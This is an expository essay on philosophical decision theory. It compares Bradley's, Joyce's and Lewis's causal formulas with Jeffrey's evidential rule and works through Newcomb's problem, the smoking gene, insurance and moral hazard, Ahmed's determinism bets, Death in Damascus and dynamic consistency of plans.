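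Gallow proves that the sums agree when each dependency hypothesis, together with the action, fixes the chances of all outcomes, and both the agent's conditional credences and her suppositions follow those chances. The sums can differ if she has information about how a chance process will turn out. In an example from Elstein and Williams, a fair coin is in the air and a trusted oracle has announced that it will land heads. If the agent's credence in heads is 0.99 and she can bet £10 on heads at even odds, the bet is worth £9.80 by Lewis's formula. It is worth nothing if her suppositional probability has to match the chance.

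If she trusts the oracle, she should bet. This counts against always tying supposition to chance, but not against Joyce's formula, which is compatible with other ways of supposing. Bradley's expert rule gives Lewis's answer, provided the expert can know whatever the oracle knows. *The faulty signal problem* (Listwa 2018) presents a different case, in which Listwa thinks imaging does better than Lewis's theory. Lewis still conditions on the action within each dependency hypothesis, and Listwa argues that this partly keeps the evidential theorist's view of the agent as a producer of evidence.

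Joyce and Bradley start from different foundations, even where their sums agree. In *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, Joyce holds that no decision theory is complete without a theorem connecting its rule of choice to constraints on the agent's individual attitudes. His theorem starts from preferences held under suppositions, such as preferring B on the supposition of A to D on the supposition of C. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it yields either causal or evidential decision theory, depending on how one interprets the probabilities. Bradley starts from a single ranking of prospects, some of which are conditionals. In *A representation theorem for a decision theory with conditionals*, he interprets this ranking as a preference for receiving one piece of news over another.

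### Whether conditionals make a theory causal

An agent can rank pieces of news without considering what causes what, so a theory built on conditionals may not be causal. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues that decision theory should use counterfactuals and that this makes it a rival to causal decision theory. Gallow replies that the classic causal theories, including Lewis's and Joyce's, were always counterfactual, and points out that they need counterfactuals of a particular kind.

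Suppose someone takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. She could naturally say that if she had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and she would have a million dollars. She could also naturally say that if she had taken one box, he would still have predicted two, and she would have nothing. A causal theorist needs the second reading, because it holds fixed everything except her choice and what her choice influences.

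So Bradley's theory is causal only when the agent evaluates its conditionals by interventional supposition. Bradley explains this kind of supposition partly in causal terms, since the agent suspends her beliefs about what would have had to cause the action. If the conditionals are instead indicative, Adams's Thesis sets the credence in "if A, then w" at P(w | A), and the shared formula becomes Jeffrey's. Bradley is inclined to think that indicative and subjunctive conditionals have the same content and differ only in how people evaluate them. If so, the onlooker's credence in "if Jim invests, he makes a profit" is 0.82 or 0.1 depending on how she supposes that he invests, and adding the conditional to the list of prospects does not determine which number she should use.

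"Causal" here refers to influence over whether something happens, not to being its cause. In one of Hedden's examples, you want a window broken, and someone else's rock is about to break it. If you throw your own rock, it will knock the other one aside and break the window. Your throw would then cause the breaking, but the window will break whether or not you throw. P*_A(broken) is therefore 1 for both options, and since throwing takes effort, by the shared formula you should not throw.

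### The dispute over conditional desirability

Bradley and Joyce still disagree about what desirability under a supposition is. For evidential supposition, Bradley uses the measure from his second axiom, V(B given A) = V(AB) − V(A). If B is A itself, this is V(A) − V(A) = 0, so every action has zero desirability on the supposition that the agent performs it. Bradley compares the measure to conditional probability, arguing that just as the probability of getting wet given rain does not depend on how likely rain is, the desirability of getting wet given rain should leave out how good or bad the rain is.

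Joyce thinks that an agent needs an absolute measure of how good things would be if both A and B were true in order to choose. In his example, someone is deciding between birding and surfing without knowing whether her friend will bring binoculars or a wetsuit. Suppose that her credence that the friend will bring binoculars is 0.6, whichever activity she chooses and whichever she learns she will choose, and that she thinks she is equally likely to choose either.

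| | Binoculars (0.6) | Wetsuit (0.4) | Value of the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birding | 5 | −3 | 1.8 |
| Surfing | −6 | 4.5 | −1.8 |

She should go birding, but Joyce is right that she cannot work this out by comparing Bradley's conditional desirabilities alone. Birding given birding is worth 0, and so is surfing given surfing. Binoculars given birding are worth 5 − 1.8 = 3.2, while a wetsuit given surfing is worth 4.5 + 1.8 = 6.3. The wetsuit makes more difference because surfing is such a poor prospect without it.

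Bradley replies that she doesn't have to. The shared formula uses only the four desirabilities in the table, and she assigns all of them from her present point of view. Joyce describes her as comparing the status quo on the supposition of birding with the status quo on the supposition of surfing, while Bradley describes her as comparing the situation she expects to reach by birding with the one she expects to reach by surfing. Both descriptions give 1.8 and −1.8.

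Bradley's point is correct, but only if the outcomes are complete, meaning that they settle everything the agent cares about. "Eating at Chez Posh and enjoying the meal" is highly desirable in Jeffrey's sense partly because it is evidence of being rich. Using that desirability in the formula would repeat the mistake that causal decision theory is meant to correct, so the diner has to distinguish enjoying the meal while rich from enjoying it while poor. Gallow proves that a complete outcome has the same desirability with or without the supposition. The agent still has to suppose each action in turn to find the probabilities, so Bradley has removed supposition only from the agent's judgements of value.

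Bradley concedes to Joyce that absolute measures are legitimate and sometimes useful, and that people can compare desirabilities across suppositions, as with the 3.2 and 6.3 above. He still refuses to treat such comparisons as basic and derive numerical desirabilities from them. In the book he argued that nobody can evaluate things from two standpoints at once. In 2022 he added that people cannot make these comparisons unless they already have at least rough numerical desirabilities.

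Bradley's own theory avoids the objection about standpoints, because his agent ranks whole conditionals from her current standpoint, but the objection about numbers seems to apply to it. By his second axiom, the desirability of "if X, then Y" is V(Y given X) · P(X). To rank "if I go birding, my friend brings binoculars" against "if I go surfing, my friend brings a wetsuit", the agent must weigh the same 3.2 and 6.3 and also judge how likely she is to go birding or surfing. So if she needs rough numbers to make Joyce's comparisons, she needs them at least as much to make Bradley's.

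## Working through Newcomb's problem and similar cases

To apply Bradley and Joyce's shared formula to Newcomb's problem, the agent needs her credence in each complete outcome under interventional supposition. She cares only about money, so an outcome is complete once it settles how much she gets.

Suppose she is as likely to take one box as both, and the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. The table gives her credences in pairs of worlds. The columns show what she would get if she took only the opaque box.

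| Actual world | Would get $1,000,000 | Would get nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box, million there | 0.495 | 0 |
| Takes one box, box empty | 0 | 0.005 |
| Takes both, million there | 0.005 | 0 |
| Takes both, box empty | 0 | 0.495 |

The first column adds up to 0.5, the interventional weight for the million. The evidential weight comes only from the rows in which she takes one box, and is 0.495 / 0.5 = 0.99.

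The interventional weight is just her credence that the million is in the box. Writing q for this credence, the two options are worth

one box: q × 1,000,000 + (1 − q) × 0 = 1,000,000q

both: q × 1,001,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000 = 1,000,000q + 1,000.

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever q is. As she comes to expect that she will take both, she should also expect that the predictor foresaw it, so q falls from 0.5 towards 0.01. The value of taking one box then falls from $500,000 towards $10,000, and the value of taking both falls from $501,000 towards $11,000.

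The argument depends on using the same q for both options. Bradley's rule about the ideal expert justifies this, because the expert already knows what is in the box. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives an informal version of this reasoning, in which a friend has seen inside the opaque box and will signal which choice would be better for you. She will signal "take both" whether or not the million is there, so you know her advice without seeing the signal.

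Schwarz, crediting Brian Skyrms, also describes an odd consequence of the evidential rule. The predictor threatens to show the agent what is in the box unless she pays $100,000. If she saw the contents, she would take both boxes even under the evidential rule, so she expects only about $11,000 if she refuses to pay. If she pays and then takes one box, she expects $890,000. Under the evidential rule, she should therefore pay $100,000 to avoid learning something relevant to her choice.

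### Smoking and a common cause

Reuben Stern defines Newcomb problems as cases in which one action dominates the others according to causal decision theory, while evidential decision theory counts against it. Philosophers have looked for more realistic examples than the two boxes. After the link between smoking and cancer became widely known in the 1950s, tobacco companies suggested that a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, and one example is based on this suggestion. Suppose someone believes it and is sure that smoking itself does no harm. In Schwarz's chapter, this person values the possible results as follows.

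| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −9 | 1 |
| Do not smoke | −10 | 0 |

Her credence in cancer is 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she does not. By Jeffrey's rule, smoking is worth (−9 × 0.8) + (1 × 0.2) = −7 and not smoking is worth −10 × 0.2 = −2, so she should not smoke.

Supposing interventionally that she smokes does not change her credence that she has the gene or her credence that she will get cancer. If her credence in cancer is c, smoking is worth 1 − 10c and not smoking is worth −10c, so smoking is better by 1 for every value of c. If she thinks she is equally likely to smoke or not, c is 0.5, so smoking is worth −4 and not smoking is worth −5.

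Evidentialists reply that a realistic smoker would already have the relevant evidence. If the gene works by causing a desire to smoke, she can tell whether she has the desire, and acting on it gives her no further evidence about the gene. Her two conditional credences are then equal, so she should smoke by Jeffrey's rule too. Philosophers call this the tickle defence because it assumes the agent can feel the "tickle" of the desire. The defence is plausible for smoking, but it does not help with Newcomb's problem unless the agent can observe in herself whatever the predictor relied on.

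The tickle defence is also less convincing in a prisoner's dilemma with a similar partner. In Schwarz's version, you each get five years in prison if you both confess and one year if you both stay silent. If only one of you confesses, that one goes free and the other gets eight years. You are 80 per cent confident that your partner will choose as you do. By Jeffrey's rule, confessing is worth −4 and silence −2.4, so you should stay silent. But if your credence that your partner confesses is r whichever option you suppose you take, confessing is worth −5r and silence −1 − 7r, so confessing is better whatever the value of r.

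### Insurance and moral hazard

In all these cases, the agent could use Savage's formula to get the causal answer, with the same probabilities for every option. This does not work when the option influences the state. In an example from Bradley's draft, someone who buys health insurance may take less care of her health, so buying it makes illness more likely. Economists call this moral hazard. Bradley gives no numbers, but suppose for illustration that the probability of illness is 0.1 without insurance and 0.2 with it.

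| | Good health | Illness |
|---|---|---|
| Buy insurance | −8 | −20 |
| Do not buy | 0 | −100 |

With a fixed weight of 0.1 for illness, buying is worth (−8 × 0.9) + (−20 × 0.1) = −9.2 and not buying is worth −10, so she should buy. Raising the fixed weight does not change this, since any fixed weight above one eleventh favours buying. With interventional weights, buying is worth (−8 × 0.8) + (−20 × 0.2) = −10.4, so she should not buy.

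Jeffrey's weights give the same answer as the interventional ones, as long as buying insurance is not also a sign of poor health. Insurance and illness are then correlated only because one influences the other.

| | Fixed weights | Jeffrey's weights | Interventional weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both | Take one | Take both |
| Smoking | Smoke | Do not smoke | Smoke |
| Insurance | Buy | Do not buy | Do not buy |

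By a causal theorist's standards, only interventional weights give the right answer in all three cases. Fixed weights give the wrong answer for insurance, and Jeffrey's weights do so for the other two.

Savage could avoid the error by choosing different states. Bradley says that this would mean identifying all the genetic, environmental and historical factors that connect buying insurance with illness, which can be very difficult. But he also mentions Robert Stalnaker's suggestion, which avoids listing these factors by making each state a conjunction of conditionals about what each action would lead to. If insurance never prevents illness, there are three such states.

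| | Ill either way (0.1) | Ill only if insured (0.1) | Well either way (0.8) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy insurance | −20 | −20 | −8 | −10.4 |
| Do not buy | −100 | 0 | 0 | −10 |

Her choice does not influence which of these states she is in, so fixed weights now give the causal answer. However, the states include counterfacts. If she stays uninsured and well, the middle state requires a fact about the illness she would have had with insurance. Bradley's semantics supplies such facts, but someone who shares Hájek's doubts about them would have to use chances of illness instead.

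### Why indicative conditionals do not restate the option

Bradley's 2007 derivation of Savage's formula does not amount to a causal decision theory for cases like Newcomb's problem, even though the formula gives the causal answer there. The derivation would represent taking both boxes as the conjunction "if the million is there, I take both, and if it is not, I take both". These conditionals are indicative, so they obey Adams's Thesis.

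Suppose again that q is 0.5 and the predictor is 99 per cent accurate. The agent's credence in "if the million is there, I take both" equals her credence that she takes both given that the million is there, which is 0.005 / 0.5 = 0.01. The whole conjunction cannot be more probable than 0.01. But her credence in "I take both" is 0.5, so the conjunction and the option are different prospects.

They also differ in desirability. The conjunction is worth $501,000 by Savage's formula, because learning that she takes both boxes whatever the opaque one contains is not evidence about its contents. Learning only that she takes both is worth $11,000 by Jeffrey's rule, because it is evidence that the opaque box is empty. This difference doesn't appear in the bus example because the traveller's choice is independent of the traffic, so "if the traffic is heavy, I take the bus" is exactly as probable for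 her as "I take the bus".

Interventional supposition removes the mismatch. If someone were to put the million in the box without the agent's knowledge, she would still choose as she actually does, so her credence in "if the million were there, I would take both" is 0.5. But the second axiom of the 2007 derivation leads to Adams's Thesis, which these conditionals violate, so a causal theorist cannot simply adopt that derivation and needs a separate argument for the axioms.

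In *Conditionals in Causal Decision Theory*, Cantwell (2012) combines a generalised version of Stalnaker's semantics with branching time, and argues that the resulting indicative conditionals are well suited to causal decision theory. So the mismatch is a problem for Bradley's account of indicatives, but not necessarily for other accounts.

### Bradley's own position

It is hard to say which side Bradley takes in the book. According to the Rationality Hypothesis in the 2015 draft, a rational agent prefers one prospect to another exactly when she expects more benefit "conditional on the truth of the former" than on that of the latter. He adds the Choice Principle, that she should choose the available option she most prefers. If "conditional on" has its usual meaning, the two principles amount to Jeffrey's rule, and she should take one box. Joyce has described Bradley's picture of decision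 theory as broadly evidentialist.

Bradley writes in the draft that Newcomb's problem, and everyday cases where correlation is a poor guide to an action's effects, count against using one probability function for everything. He leaves open what the right measure is, and promises that a later chapter will derive "a particular formulation of causal decision theory". In the summary of the published chapter 9, he says he will compare several theories and defend one, but he does not identify it there as causal.

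Seamus Bradley suggests that these passages might fit together because, within the book's framework, evidential and causal theorists can treat their dispute as one about what an act is. For an evidentialist, the option is the plain fact "I take both", while a causal theorist can describe it by what would happen if the agent took both. Both theorists can then tell the agent to choose the option she most prefers. This clarifies where they disagree but does not settle which description a deliberating agent should use.

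In *Conditionals*, Mellor and Bradley (2020) offer a reason to prefer the causal description. Someone who pays extra to fly first class does so because she believes that if she pays she will fly first class, and that if she does not pay she will not. For either choice to succeed as a means to its end, both conditionals must be true, although she will make only one of their "if" parts true. So the conditionals she acts on must be true or false independently of what she does.

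Mellor and Bradley contrast these with conditionals that people believe only on the evidence of the action. One example is that if Jim does invest, he will make money. "If I take one box, I will get a million" also fits this description, since the agent's belief in it rests on what her choice would indicate. Mellor and Bradley do not apply the contrast to Newcomb's problem, and they set aside disputes about which probabilities a decision-maker should use.

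Bradley had accepted causal decision theory by 2022, but in the paper where he says so, he restates the Rationality Hypothesis as a requirement to maximise expected benefit "conditional on the choice". These statements are consistent only if "conditional on" can mean interventional supposition. Taking both boxes follows from the rule he now endorses, but this inference rests on his later position and can't be attributed to the book.

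### What an evidentialist can reply

The fact that one-boxers end up richer does not help the evidentialist's case, because the one-boxers who found a million had better options to begin with. Schwarz's chapter compares them with people who fly business class, who are richer than other passengers but did not become rich by flying that way.

Evidentialists do better to produce cases in which the causal rule itself looks bad. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment accepts that Newcomb's problem supports causal decision theory, but thinks that Arif Ahmed's examples support evidential decision theory. To see how an example could do this, suppose an agent is certain that the distant past and the laws of nature determine everything she does. She must accept either Bet 1 or Bet 2, and both are bets on whether the past and the laws determine that she accepts Bet 1.

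| | They determine that she accepts Bet 1 | They do not |
|---|---|---|
| Accept Bet 1 | Win $10 | Lose $50 |
| Accept Bet 2 | Win $50 | Lose $10 |

If she accepts Bet 1, then the past and the laws determined that she would, and she wins $10. If she accepts Bet 2, then they did not determine that she would accept Bet 1, and she loses $10. But she cannot influence the past or the laws, and with both held fixed, Bet 2 is $40 better in each column. So by the causal rule she should accept Bet 2, even though she is certain to lose $10.

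This seems to be the evidentialist's best reply. In Newcomb's problem all four outcomes are possible, since the predictor sometimes makes mistakes, but here the dominance argument relies on two outcomes that the agent knows are impossible. A causal theorist could refuse to hold both the past and the laws fixed, but would have to explain which to give up. Kment concludes that getting all the cases right requires a new account. His own is still based on what happens in possible worlds that match the actual one in the facts that the decision does not causally affect.

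The causal rule's recommendation can also change as the agent deliberates. In a case from Schwarz's chapter, a man must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, and Death, an excellent predictor, is already committed to waiting in the city where he expects the man to go. The more the man inclines towards Aleppo, the more likely he thinks it is that Death will be there, and the better Damascus looks. If he then inclines towards Damascus, Aleppo looks better. Jeffrey's weights do not shift, because the probability of meeting Death in a city, given that the man goes there, is high whatever he is inclined to do. In Newcomb's problem the causal recommendation is stable, since taking both boxes is always worth $1,000 more. But Bradley's interventional weights depend on the agent's current credences, so his rule needs an account of what to do when deliberating changes them.

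### Plans

Many decisions involve several choices, with new information arriving in between. Huttegger and Rothfus (2021), in *Bradley Conditionals and Dynamic Choice*, use Bradley's conditionals to describe plans for such decisions. A plan is a conjunction of conditionals, such as "if I learn that demand has risen, I increase production, and if I learn that it has fallen, I reduce it". They ask when an agent who maximises desirability is dynamically consistent, meaning that a plan she judges best at the start remains best at every later point she reaches by following it.

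An agent may not keep preferring the plan she chose if "if X, then Y" just means "either X is false or Y is true". A plan is then equivalent to a disjunction of the ways it could turn out, and its truth can be evidence about which of them will happen. Suppose plan A would lead to a result worth 1 if demand rises and 10 if it falls, while plan B would lead to 2 and 11. B is better in both cases. But if demand is 90% likely to fall given that A is true, and 90% likely to rise given that B is true, then A is worth 9.1 and B only 2.9. The agent will choose A at the start, and then prefer B's continuation whatever she learns.

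Huttegger and Rothfus prove that this cannot happen if the conditionals have two properties that Bradley attributes to indicatives. The first is additivity, which means that the value of a plan is the sum of the values of its separate conditionals. The second is the Indicative Property, which means that the agent prefers "if X, then Y" to "if X, then Z" exactly when she prefers X and Y together to X and Z together. Additivity implies that a best plan contains the best available conditional for each thing she might learn, since otherwise replacing one would improve the plan. The Indicative Property implies that the act specified by that conditional is still best once she has learned it. The proof assumes that she updates her credences and desirabilities by conditioning on what she learns.

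There is a good reason for using indicatives here. For example, a man with low self-esteem might be sure that a prestigious law firm will not offer him a job. If he did get an offer, he would conclude that the firm was not so prestigious after all and the job was not worth taking. He thinks he should accept if he were to get an offer, but decline if he does get one. His plan should be to decline, because he will have to act on what he learns about the firm from the offer. A causal theorist can agree, since she can use evidential supposition for what the agent might learn and interventional supposition for what he might do.

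The theorem concerns desirability, however, so it shows only that a causal theorist's judgements about good news are consistent over time, not that her choices are. Bradley asks which properties of conditionals would make causal choices consistent. He notes that there is no settled account of a plan's causal value while the agent is waiting for information. He suggests averaging the causal values of the actions she might then perform, weighting each by the probability of the event it depends on, but says more work is needed.

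His suggestion does not cover a difficulty that arises from the agent's own choices. Huttegger and Rothfus's proof requires that making a choice never reverses a ranking of plans by desirability. This holds because a plan's desirability already reflects what its first step would indicate. A plan's causal value does not, so making a choice can reverse a ranking by causal value. Schwarz discusses a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent also bets on whether the predictor was accurate. If she expects to take one box, she thinks the million is probably there, so the best plan by the causal rule is to take both boxes and bet that the predictor was wrong. Once she has taken both, she thinks the predictor probably foresaw it, and the bet looks bad. Schwarz concludes that causal theorists should not accept every requirement of dynamic consistency. Rothfus (2022), in *A plan-based causal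 decision theory*, instead revises the causal theory to remove a discrepancy in how its supporters usually value present and future acts.
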